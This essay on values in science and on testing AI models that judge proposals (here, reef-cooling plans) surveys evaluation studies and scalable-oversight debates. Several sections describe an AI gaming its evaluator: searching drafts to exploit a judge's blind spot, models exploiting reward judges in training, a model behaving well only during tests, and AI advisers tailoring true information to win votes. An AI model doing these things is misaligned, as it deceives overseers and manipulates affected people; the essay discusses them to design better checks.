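In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. He pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of being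 wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that this is the right probability.

Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours raises the risk of overstating the danger, and leaving them out raises the risk of understating it. This choice affects the probability that Jeffrey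 would have the scientist report.

Claim C involves a similar choice about how far the catch must fall for a run to count as bad. If the catch fell by almost that much in 10 more runs, a slightly lower threshold would have raised the share of bad runs from 3 per cent to 8.

Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good way to organise a panel. The physicist and the statistician have no special knowledge of how bad it would be for a town to lose its catch, so they should not set the threshold. But Douglas shows that they can't keep values out just by reporting a number. They should list their borderline choices and say how different choices would change the number.

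### When the judges stay split

A split panel can start by reporting how it is split. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a useful format for this. Under guidance it adopted in 2010, its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They state probabilities on a separate scale, where "likely" means at least 66 per cent.

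Reporting evidence and agreement separately preserves information that is lost in a single score. An average of 0.20 for E could come from five ethicists who all gave it 0.20, or from four who gave it 0.05 and one who gave it 0.80. In the second case, the company should find out why the fifth ethicist scored it so much higher. Likewise, "limited evidence, high agreement" on P might mean that several physicists trust the same untested model, and that a month of measurements would be worth paying for.

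The IPCC's categories fit E less well, because nobody can measure whether a risk is permissible. The panel could instead report which arguments it considered, which objections they survived, and how many members accepted each argument.

Another option is a smaller trial that the company can stop. The company could spray for one week, well away from the two unwilling towns, and measure the clouds and the drift of the salt. The results would be evidence about P and perhaps about the winds in C. The threshold may also be lower, because a mistake would do less harm. If a false acceptance were only twice as bad as a false rejection, the panel would need a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.90.

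A small trial may let the panel act without settling whether consent can be overridden. Ben and Alice could both approve a week of spraying that puts no unwilling town at serious risk, even if they would disagree about the full season. But any harm must be reversible, and switching off the pumps won't restore a catch that the boats have already lost. Once the company has bought the pumps and hired a crew, it will have a reason to keep going, so the panel should decide beforehand which results would end the trial and who may stop it.

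The panel can also reject the plan. It should then say which claim failed and what would change its mind, because getting the consent of two towns is a very different task from measuring the clouds for a month. Wrongly rejecting the plan would let coral die that the trial could have saved, as would putting off the decision until after the summer.

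## Testing whether the evaluator applies the standard

If an AI drafts hundreds of reef plans, the company will probably give Alice's rubric to an AI model and let it reject most of the plans. The model will return a score for every criterion whether or not it applies the criteria correctly, so the company has to test it first.

### Agreement with experts

The usual test compares the model's verdicts with those of experts. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) collected 1,100 questions about law and finance from 182 professionals, who also wrote yes-or-no criteria for the answers. For 101 of the questions, two experts and several AI models separately marked which criteria two chatbots' answers met. The two experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement with the two experts was 0.603 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.605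 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *PRBench* uses o4-mini as its judge because it did about as well as a second expert and cost less to run.

In a separate check, an independent expert accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria as valid. The experts who applied the criteria agreed less with one another, with a kappa of 0.589. If the answers met about half the criteria, that kappa would mean the experts gave the same verdict about 80 per cent of the time. Professionals can therefore accept nearly all of a written standard and still disagree fairly often about whether an answer meets it.

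In *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals by nine AI systems. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The best three judge models had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such models are a reasonable proxy for experts.

This comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are, because averaging two people's scores cancels out some of their quirks. A third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of the first two would correlate with their average at 0.56 / √((1 + 0.56)/2), or about 0.63. So the models were probably a little worse than a third expert, although 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

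A model can match the experts well by this measure without applying anyone's standard. Suppose Alice and Ben each judge 100 plans and pass half of them. They agree on 80, which gives a kappa of 0.6. A model gives their shared verdict on those 80 and splits the other 20 at random, siding with Alice on ten and with Ben on ten. It agrees with each of them on 90 plans, for a kappa of 0.8. The model seems to do better than either expert, but it is guessing on the plans where their standards differ. The company chose Alice because of those plans, so it should look at the model's verdicts on them separately.

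Experts can also share a mistake. If Alice and Ben both forget to check whether half a degree of cooling would save the coral, a model that does check will score worse for it.

### Scores against a reference rater

The company could instead compare the model with Alice alone. LMCA, the collection of rated critiques, does roughly this, because most of its critiques have a rating only from Emery Cooper. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the human overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

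LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20 per cent comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. The last 20 per cent comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions, mostly about what an agent should do when others can predict its behaviour or when it is dealing with copies of itself.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91, because human ratings are noisy. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect the best models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling in about August 2027. Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent of the questions on DTBench right, so that part of the index can no longer separate the best models.

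A model's scores can correlate highly with a person's and still be too lenient. Suppose Alice gives five plans 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the model adds 0.2 to every score. The correlation is 1, but if a plan needs 0.5 to pass, Alice passes two plans and the model passes four. The company should therefore check whether the model and Alice pass the same plans, as well as whether they rank the plans similarly.

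A model could also do well on LMCA by recognising who wrote a critique. According to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, the long critiques the raters wrote themselves are almost always strong, and a disproportionate number of the model-written ones are weak. A judge that preferred the raters' writing style would get many of the rankings right.

A bad verdict can also come with a convincing explanation. Cooper gave 0 to the critique that Aunt Dahlia's first premise already contains an "ought", but Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Its explanation was that the premise introduces a moral claim through the content of her belief. But the premise only reports what she believes.

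### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach a model the raters' standard directly. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Training moved those probabilities towards the human rating. It also gave some credit for nearby digits, since a rater who gave 0.7 might easily have given 0.6.

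The researchers measured how well the model ranked critiques of the same position. When it put two critiques in the wrong order, the error was the difference between their human ratings, so reversing a 0.9 and a 0.1 gave an error of 0.8, but reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 gave an error of only 0.02. The untrained model's average error was about 0.11, compared with about 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned at length. The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five ways. Training reduced the error on the test critiques every time and closed about half of the gap to Opus.

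Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. The table covers the critiques that the human expert rated 0.1 or lower in one test set.

| Author of the weak critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have given the high scores in the first row because it mistook fluent writing for good argument. The way the critiques were selected may also have raised the scores. Judge models had helped select LMCA's AI-written critiques, so some weak ones got in partly because judges tended to overrate them. Training might only have taught the model to distrust a certain style.

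The researchers therefore tested the model on reworded critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained version, so it had not just memorised phrases. The results were less clear on Mandarin translations, where training made the model worse in two of the five splits. The researchers may have stopped training too early, since training for four times as long in one of the splits cut the error to about 0.05 in both languages.

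This is good evidence that the judge isn't relying on the simplest shortcuts, but rewriting doesn't remove every cue. For example, a judge might favour any critique that concedes a point before objecting, and a paraphrase would normally keep the concession. For the reef, the company could pair each rewrite with a second version that changes one fact. Changing a town's vote from yes to no should lower the score for consent, however reassuring the rest of the text sounds, while changing only the town's name should not affect it.

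### Planted errors and bad objections

The company can test the other criteria the same way, by adding a mistake to a plan that Alice has passed and seeing whether the model finds it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides material for such tests in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the artificial language Lojban. Its five datasets contain long answers that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated to show the specific errors. For some of the datasets, AI models inserted errors, which people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

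Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on AI oversight had measured only whether a judge correctly accepted or rejected an answer. A judge that rejects a bad answer for a bad reason is less likely to judge the next one correctly. On some tasks, the human experts did better than the best models available in early 2025.

Suppose the company takes 40 plans that Alice has passed and plants one error in each of 20. In one, the proof covers the seasonal average instead of the hottest week. In another, the AI counts two towns as willing though neither has answered. The model rejects 18 of the 20 altered plans but names the planted error in only 11 of those. It also rejects 6 of the 20 unaltered plans, so it probably rejected some of the other seven altered plans only by luck. The unaltered plans matter because without them, a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

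A test like this also works for ethical arguments, as long as the planted error clearly violates Alice's standard. It can't show whether the model would detect an error the company has never thought of.

An evaluator also has to recognise a bad objection. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested this in *The Counterexample Game*, using a game that philosophy students play. One player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first player repairs the definition. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for 20 concepts. Five people, three of them philosophy graduate students, then judged 60 of the counterexamples, and so did Opus 4.5.

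Everyone accepted that a miserable professional poker player is a counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". Opus also accepted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a later definition, citing psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people rejected it because they did not think it was a game. Overall, the people accepted 32 per cent of the counterexamples on average, and Opus accepted 60 per cent.

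Opus was too lenient, which a company looking only at kappa would have missed. When Opus and a person disagreed about whether a counterexample was valid, Opus accepted it in 96 of 108 cases. Yet Opus's kappa with each of the five people ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, while pairs of people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, so it seemed to agree with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. The judge models in *Idea2Plan* were also too lenient. Kappa doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections, so the company should count them separately. It should also avoid using the same model to write and judge plans. Opus was judging counterexamples that its own copies had written, which may have made it more lenient.

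The game became less productive as it went on. By Opus's own lenient count, 69 per cent of the first counterexamples were valid, but no more than about 30 per cent of those from the sixth round onwards. In longer games between different models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of its accuracy stopped improving after the second round. Many repairs addressed invalid objections. A reef plan could similarly fill up with unnecessary safeguards if the AI kept revising it to satisfy a judge that could not tell good objections from bad ones.

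### Contradictions without an answer key

Some mistakes can be detected without an expert's verdict. ACCoRD tests whether probabilities or preferences from separate copies of a model are consistent with each other. For example, the probability that the climate model fits the clouds cannot be lower than the probability that it fits the clouds *and* the catch stays normal. If a judge gives 0.6 for the first and 0.7 for the second, it has made a mistake, whatever the true probabilities are. The dataset contains nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that people have checked and approved.

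Cooper and colleagues think that when a model answers a set of questions inconsistently, there is good reason not to trust its reasoning about those questions by default. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the model deserves trust. A judge that put every risk to the towns at zero could be perfectly consistent. Alice and Ben, who disagree about whether to spray, can also both be consistent.

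Comparing two judges gives the company another test that needs no answer key. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that when two judges disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, while judges who agree may both be right or both be wrong.

Suppose two AI judges decide whether each of 20 plans meets the rubric, and they disagree about eight. One of them must be wrong about each of those eight, so at least one judge has made four or more mistakes and is at most 80 per cent accurate on these plans. If the company requires 90 per cent accuracy, at least one judge has failed, though the company can't tell which from the disagreements alone.

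Sometimes the judges' totals are enough to show that at least one of them falls short, without comparing verdicts question by question. Corrada-Emmanuel uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test in which a judge prefers one of two chatbot answers or declares a tie. The researchers who built the test chose the first answer 5 times, chose the second 10 times and declared 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. These totals show that the two judges cannot both have been right at least 70 per cent of the time on each of the three kinds of case. GPT-4 chose the first answer only 4 times, so it could have been right in 70 per cent of the cases where that answer was better only if there were at most 5 of them. Similarly, its 3 ties allow at most 4 real ties, and the researchers' 10 choices of the second answer allow at most 14 cases in which that answer was better. These limits add up to 23 cases,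 but there were 25. The related paper *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes alarms based on this reasoning, which never go off unless at least one judge has fallen below the required level.

That guarantee depends on there being a right answer. When Alice and Ben disagree about claim E, neither has necessarily made a mistake. But once the company has adopted Alice's standard, an AI judge has to decide whether a plan meets it. If two AI judges disagree about a plan on which Alice has a settled view, at least one has misapplied her standard. Choosing her therefore makes the test usable for ethical claims, though the test can't show that she was the right choice.

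### The format of the test

A model's result can depend on how the tester asks the question. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the premises of well-known arguments from three encyclopedia articles about moral theories and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score requires finding most of the right claims and adding few wrong ones.

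Many of the low scores came from the format. When asked to list every conclusion that followed, models often gave several when the answer key contained one. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Asking for a single conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20. When Kierans and colleagues retested five models and picked the best format for each, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because choosing the best result afterwards also selects for luck. When all the models used the same improved format, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

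If a model split a correct conclusion into two correct halves, the judge model could give it zero, because neither half matched the answer key by itself. The judge's kappa with the human grader was only about 0.52. The researchers had chosen the judge using answers from just two models, so it may have been less reliable with models that write differently.

Models often did as well or better when the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises. The models had probably memorized these famous arguments. A company that tested its judge on the trolley problem might likewise learn only that the model could repeat what philosophers usually say about it. New cases in the same format as the real plans would make a better test.

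The company should also give the judge the same plan in several formats. If the judge passes the plan as a table but rejects it as prose, neither score is reliable.

### What happens when people carry out the plans

Expert ratings are predictions of how well an idea will work, and they can be wrong. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si and colleagues, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one research idea, which came from either a person or an AI model. Reviewers then assessed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, which removed the lead the AI's ideas had held before they were carried out. Liu and colleagues also cite several expert studies suggesting that more novel ideas may be less feasible.

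In two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), AI agents did all the engineering for an open-ended research question, and the researchers who had originally worked on the question rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approach. But they were judging completed work, which can reveal problems that nobody could have seen in a proposal.

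The reef plan's outcome can show whether the water cooled and whether the coral survived, but it would reveal much less about the risk to the towns. A normal season has a 97 per cent chance if the risk of a bad catch is 3 per cent, and an 85 per cent chance if the risk is 15 per cent, so one normal season hardly favours either estimate. Twenty in a row would favour the lower one by about 14 to 1 if the seasons were independent, but the company can't wait that long to choose a judge.

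Outcomes are also missing for every plan the judge rejected, so a judge that turned down many sound plans could still have an excellent record on the few it passed. Outcomes also can't settle claim E, because a town that escapes harm may still have been wronged by the decision to expose it to risk.

### A search for the judge's mistakes

A judge that does well on all these tests will still make some mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how many plans it evaluates. Suppose it wrongly passes 2 per cent of unsound plans, and its errors on different plans are independent. The probability that it rejects all of 100 unsound plans is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so there is about an 87 per cent chance that it passes at least one. An AI that can produce 100 drafts and needs only one to pass can get an unsound plan approved without being good at planning or deliberately deceptive.

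The judge's errors may not be independent. If the judge has one blind spot, the drafts could all pass because they all exploit it, or all fail because none of them does. Small variations on one plan are likely to pass or fail together, so 100 of them give the AI fewer separate chances than 100 different plans would.

The judge's mistakes become a bigger problem if the AI uses the judge's scores to improve its drafts. Suppose the judge has a blind spot that makes it overrate an unsound plan only when ten yes-or-no wording choices are all made a particular way. About one random draft in 1,024 would meet that condition, so a test on ordinary plans might never reveal the blind spot. But if each of those choices raises the score slightly, the AI can change one at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and find the blind spot in at most ten steps. Searching many candidates for the one an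 evaluator scores highest also finds the evaluator's mistakes, an effect called *optimisation pressure*.

Even if the judge has no blind spot, the highest score is usually too high. If the plans' true quality and the judge's errors both follow bell-shaped curves with the same spread, about half of the winning plan's lead over the average is error. After many revisions, when the remaining drafts are nearly equal in quality, almost all of the lead is error.

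The same problem can arise when developers train a model to earn high scores from a judge. The researchers who trained the conceptual reasoning judge want to use such judges for this kind of training, but expect models to find many ways to exploit them. Liu and colleagues trained three parts of their research system with rewards that came largely from an AI judge, and each part's reward rose by about ten points out of 100. The complete system's score from an AI judge rose by only about one point. People preferred the trained system's proposals to the untrained system's more often than the reverse, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the system was exploiting the judge, since 50 test papers may have been too few to detect a small human preference. But the large rise in reward was a poor guide to how much improvement readers would notice.

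A second judge can help if the AI has not been able to adapt its drafts to that judge. If the second judge also passes 2 per cent of unsound plans, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, only 0.04 per cent will pass both. The chance that at least one of 100 unsound plans gets through falls from 87 per cent to about 4 per cent. Independence is hard to achieve, though. In Liu and colleagues' tests, each of five judge models correlated at 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four, more strongly than any of the best three correlated with the human experts. Some of that may reflect shared preferences, so the second judge should be a person or a model with very different training. Its verdict should also come last, so that the AI can't revise its drafts to suit it.

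The company can also limit the AI's search by capping the number of plans it submits. If the judge wrongly passes 2 per cent of unsound plans, the AI could submit five before the chance of a false acceptance reached 10 per cent. To allow 100 submissions at the same risk, the company would need a judge that wrongly passed only about one unsound plan in 1,000. The company could also tell the AI only whether a draft passed. In the example with ten choices of wording, the AI would then have to try about 1,000 drafts on average, because it could no longer tell when it was getting closer. Both limits also make it harder for the AI to improve a promising plan.

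Whatever limit the company sets, it should keep a record of the rejected drafts and give it to Alice with the plan that passed. Suppose the judge passes 90 per cent of sound plans and 2 per cent of unsound ones. If one draft in ten is sound, a plan that passes has about an 83 per cent chance of being sound. If only one in 1,000 is sound, the chance is about 4 per cent. Alice can't tell from the successful plan alone which situation she is in, but a long list of rejected drafts would be a good reason to read the plan more suspiciously.

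## Whether a standard reaches plans unlike any judged before

A judge that passes all these tests has shown that it can handle plans like those in the tests, but an AI may propose something new. Suppose it drafts a plan that gives every adult in the five fishing towns a personal AI adviser for the month before the vote. The advisers give only true information about the trial, but they choose the order, tone and examples to suit each person, and all five towns then vote yes.

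Alice's rubric gives this plan full marks for consent because every town has voted yes after seeing the estimated risk. But she wrote the criterion with councils and petitions in mind, not software that can predict which true sentence will change a particular fisherman's mind. She has no settled view about a vote involving such software, and none of the cases she has judged resembles it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

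Alice might hope to work out a verdict when she needs one, since judging something is often easier than making it. Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is a sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but is trivial to check. The AI researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to computer code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in a large program, but if a language model points out a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is one.

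This doesn't hold for every task. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. An evaluator can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a clear reason why they stop. Alice could likewise reject any plan whose argument she can't follow. She would reject some sound plans, and she could still be misled by a bad argument that seems clear.

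Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike suggests that researchers need not solve this problem once and for all, because they could build an AI that helps them find better techniques. This strategy depends on researchers being able to tell the AI's good proposals from its bad ones, even when the proposals are unfamiliar.

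In the discussion of the post, a critic objected that an AI searching for proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also find proposals that fool the reviewer. Paul Christiano replied that this varies by field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he said, people can recognise far more good work than they can produce, even when nobody has stated the problem formally. In other fields everything depends on complicated judgements, and recognising good work is not much easier than doing it. He put alignment research somewhere in between.

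The critic answered that judging is easy only in fields that already have precise, reliable definitions of what they study, and that alignment research has none yet. Christiano thought people can recognise such definitions much more easily than invent them. The history of calculus supports him, since mathematicians took more than a century to reach the modern definition of a limit, and students now learn it in a few weeks. He also noted that recognising good work can be far from trivial and still be much easier than producing it.

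### The cost of learning what can go wrong

Another commenter thought people would accept bad proposals too readily, because "humans are in general too easily convinced by informal arguments" with hidden flaws. The commenter cited the history of philosophy and cryptography (the design of codes), and added that turning the argument into mathematics helps only a little, because people still need an informal argument that the mathematics captures what they care about.

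Christiano replied that people find it easier to recognise a good cipher than to design one, and easier to recognise an attack than to think of it. The commenter answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption method. Cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack a good cipher must withstand before anyone could design AES, and the commenter guessed that designing it then took about a tenth as much work as making those discoveries. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

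They can both be right, because Christiano is comparing judging a plan with inventing one for someone who already has the expertise, while his critic is including the work of acquiring it. For ordinary plans, Alice already has most of that expertise. She knows that a council can vote against its residents' wishes and that a promise of compensation may leave out who pays. She has no comparable knowledge of how a month of truthful, personalised advice could go wrong. Judging that plan may still be easier than inventing it, but only after someone has found out how such plans fail.

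The same commenter asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws and act. Reviewers can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by comparing their lists. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws in the adviser plan and another, working separately, finds eight, including four of the first reviewer's ten. If the second reviewer also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, her eight imply a total of about 20. Together the two have found 14, so about six remain. This assumes that the flaws are equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. If neither knows that a certain kind of flaw exists, the estimate will be too low, which is the main danger with an unfamiliar plan.

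### Counting persuasive proposals

A third commenter roughly estimated the danger. Of all the texts of a certain length, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are proposals that would look promising to a reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. The commenter thought more review time would help, but not enough, and guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might look good during a quick check in training, 2²⁵⁰ to an expert who thinks for a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. On these figures, only about one in 10¹⁵ of the proposals that still looked good after five years would be correct.

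Christiano answered a similar argument by pointing out that it would apply equally to human authors. It would mean that almost everything people write to look like good work is persuasive and wrong, which he thought was only partly true. He suggested asking how hard it would be for a dishonest expert to fool the reviewers. If they had little time, fooling them would obviously be easier than doing good work. But if they had a long time and well-informed critics to point out flaws, he expected good work to become the easier option fairly quickly, depending on the field.

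Christiano's framing is better, because no author picks at random from all the persuasive texts. An author trying to find the truth, or an AI that closely imitates one, starts among the better ones. One commenter suggested that an AI trained only to imitate existing research would largely avoid the problem for this reason. The count is a better warning about an AI trained only on reviewers' approval, since a correct proposal and a wrong one that looks equally good would get the same approval.

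Leike doubted that people would reject every bad proposal, though he was not certain they would fail with the first AI systems able to do useful research. He was more hopeful about people who have AI help in finding flaws. He also said that wrongly accepting a proposal matters much more than wrongly rejecting one, because an AI can always produce more. When only one draft in 1,000 was sound, a plan that passed the company's judge had about a 4 per cent chance of being sound. A much stricter judge that passed 9 per cent of sound drafts instead of 90, and 0.01 per cent of unsound ones instead of 2, would raise that chance to about 47 per cent. The AI would then need to write ten times as many drafts to get the same number of sound plans accepted.

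So for an unfamiliar plan the company should choose an evaluator who is strict, has plenty of time, and can call on critics who know how this sort of plan fails. Someone who sold insurance for twenty years may be a more useful critic of the adviser plan than another ethicist.

### When no result comes back

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, explained in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research why work in some fields is harder to judge. The easiest work to judge aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Most sciences have no single number to improve, and scientists argue about whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means, but they can test predictions and check one another's mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think and argue,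 and must decide without seeing the answer.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating science and a weak one of evaluating conceptual work, citing how much longer disagreements last in philosophy and politics. This fits Chalmers's finding that philosophers have converged less than scientists. Carlsmith adds that the clearest progress in philosophy has come from formally checkable results, such as impossibility proofs. For example, anyone can check the proof of List and Pettit's theorem about voting, but a panel still has to decide which of the theorem's conditions to give up.

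Carlsmith's category also depends on timing. A claim belongs in it if nobody can test the claim before the evaluator has to decide. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions. Claim P, that the climate model fits the clouds over the reef, is an ordinary scientific claim if the company waits for a month of measurements. If the company must decide tomorrow, the physicist is in much the same position as a philosopher. Waiting can therefore make some claims easier to judge, but it won't show whether the remaining risk is permissible.

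An evaluator who can't judge a piece of work directly may still be able to judge how it was produced. Someone who doesn't understand string theory can trust a textbook on it because of what they know about the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get for AI. A researcher usually has good reason to think a colleague is trying to do honest work. With an AI, people have to study how it behaves across many situations or inspect its internal workings, and then predict how it will behave where they can't check the results.

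The company could test a judge model in this way before relying on it for unfamiliar plans. Suppose Alice has judged 50 plans in each of four areas: medicine, transport, flood defence and reefs. The company trains the model on three areas, compares its verdicts with hers in the fourth, and repeats this with each area left out in turn. If the model does well only in areas it has seen, the company should not let it judge the adviser plan. Doing well in all four would be encouraging but not enough, because Alice found all 200 plans clear enough to judge, and the adviser plan is new to her as well as to the model. A model that deliberately behaved well during tests could also pass, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously.

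Carlsmith recommends automating the experimental part of alignment research first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods such as splitting a hard judgement into small ones, or having two models debate in front of a person. This order is sensible because people can check the early results. But Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in areas like philosophy, where researchers rarely have a correct answer to compare the verdict with. He also doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task divided into small pieces and AI models debating the difficult points in front of them. On claim E, more help of this sort would probably uncover contradictions and missing facts, but it might not reduce the disagreement between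 Alice and Ben.

### Extending a standard by example

If nobody can write a rule that covers every future plan, perhaps a model can learn Alice's standard from examples and extend it as she would. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as this kind of extension. People learn a concept from a limited range of ordinary cases, then decide how it applies to strange ones. For example, someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified, true belief about the time. Most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time, so the definition of knowledge as justified true belief needs revising.

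AI researchers call the problem of whether a model will behave well on inputs unlike its training data *out-of-distribution generalisation*. Carlsmith thinks philosophers have long been working on the human version of this problem, but he doubts that every concept has one correct extension. People with different values will disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and even people with the same values may refine their ideas in different ways. They may still care a great deal that the refining is done their way, without being able to say what that way is. Carlsmith therefore writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy, and compares teaching it to bringing someone up in a culture.

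Past verdicts alone don't determine how to judge new kinds of plan. Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a town has voted and whether compensation is available, describe every possible plan. That makes 1,024 kinds of plan. If Alice has judged 100 of them, 924 remain, and 2⁹²⁴ different rules fit all her verdicts so far. A model has to select among these rules, usually by simplicity, and which rules count as simple depends on how someone chose to describe the plans.

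Two of the rules might be these:

- A yes vote counts as consent if the residents had accurate information.
- A yes vote counts as consent if the residents had accurate information and nobody tailored it to win their votes.

The two rules agree on every plan Alice has judged, because none of those plans involved tailoring. Her verdicts on another thousand ordinary plans would not show which rule is hers. Scientists face a similar problem when many curves pass through the same points, but they can take another measurement where the curves differ. The only way to test a standard of consent where the rules differ is to ask Alice for a new verdict, and she is unsure.

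Whoever chooses the examples also needs a prior view about how to recognise a right answer. If the company uses only cases on which ethicists agree, it treats agreement as a sign of truth. Carlsmith notes that one can observe where ethicists agree, but that whether they are right is a separate question. If the company uses the cases Alice feels sure about, it trusts her confidence. This is much the same circle as Chisholm's problem of the criterion, and the company can't avoid it by collecting more data. It can at least publish the list of examples, so that the towns can object to the ones they think Alice got wrong.

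Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of people extending a concept to a new case in practice, and relying less on the theoretical arguments in academic papers. For Alice, that would mean recording how she thinks through the plans in which the reef shelters a village from storms, including the ideas she tries and rejects. Two rules may lead to the same verdict for different reasons, so a record of her reasons can rule out a rule that matches her verdicts.

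### When asking changes the answer

A cautious judge model would ask Alice about anything new. Carlsmith thinks this will often be the right thing to do, but he uses the example of manipulation to explain why it may fail. People may be unable to understand the situation, there may be no time to explain it, or the way the AI explains it may determine their answer.

The adviser plan has this last problem. Suppose Alice approves of the plan if the AI first tells her about a resident who changed her mind after her adviser explained how coral shelters young fish, but objects if it first tells her about a widower whose adviser reminded him how much his late wife had loved the reef. Both stories are true, and an AI that knows how she will react to each can't choose which to tell first without influencing her verdict. To choose fairly, it needs a view about manipulation, which is what it is asking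 her about.

Taking the choice away from the AI could reduce this problem. A supporter and an opponent of the plan could each write a description, and different people could read the two in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, Alice has no stable view yet, and the company should not pick the order that gave the answer it wanted.

Carlsmith does not think every such puzzle is serious. He imagines someone who values life and comes across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation. It may be unclear whether the pattern is alive, but the features that make it unclear may also make it matter less. This is often true of borderline cases, but not of the vote, because two towns would lose the same income whether or not their consent was a borderline case. Carlsmith himself treats manipulation as an exception, because he thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems systematically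 manipulated people.

He also expects advanced models to know how people would extend their own concepts, and thinks the harder task will be getting the models to use that knowledge. Even if a model correctly predicts what Alice would say about the advisers, it might score a real plan differently, for instance if its training rewarded approvals. The company can check for this by asking the model for a prediction in one session and a score in another.

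### How much method an evaluator needs

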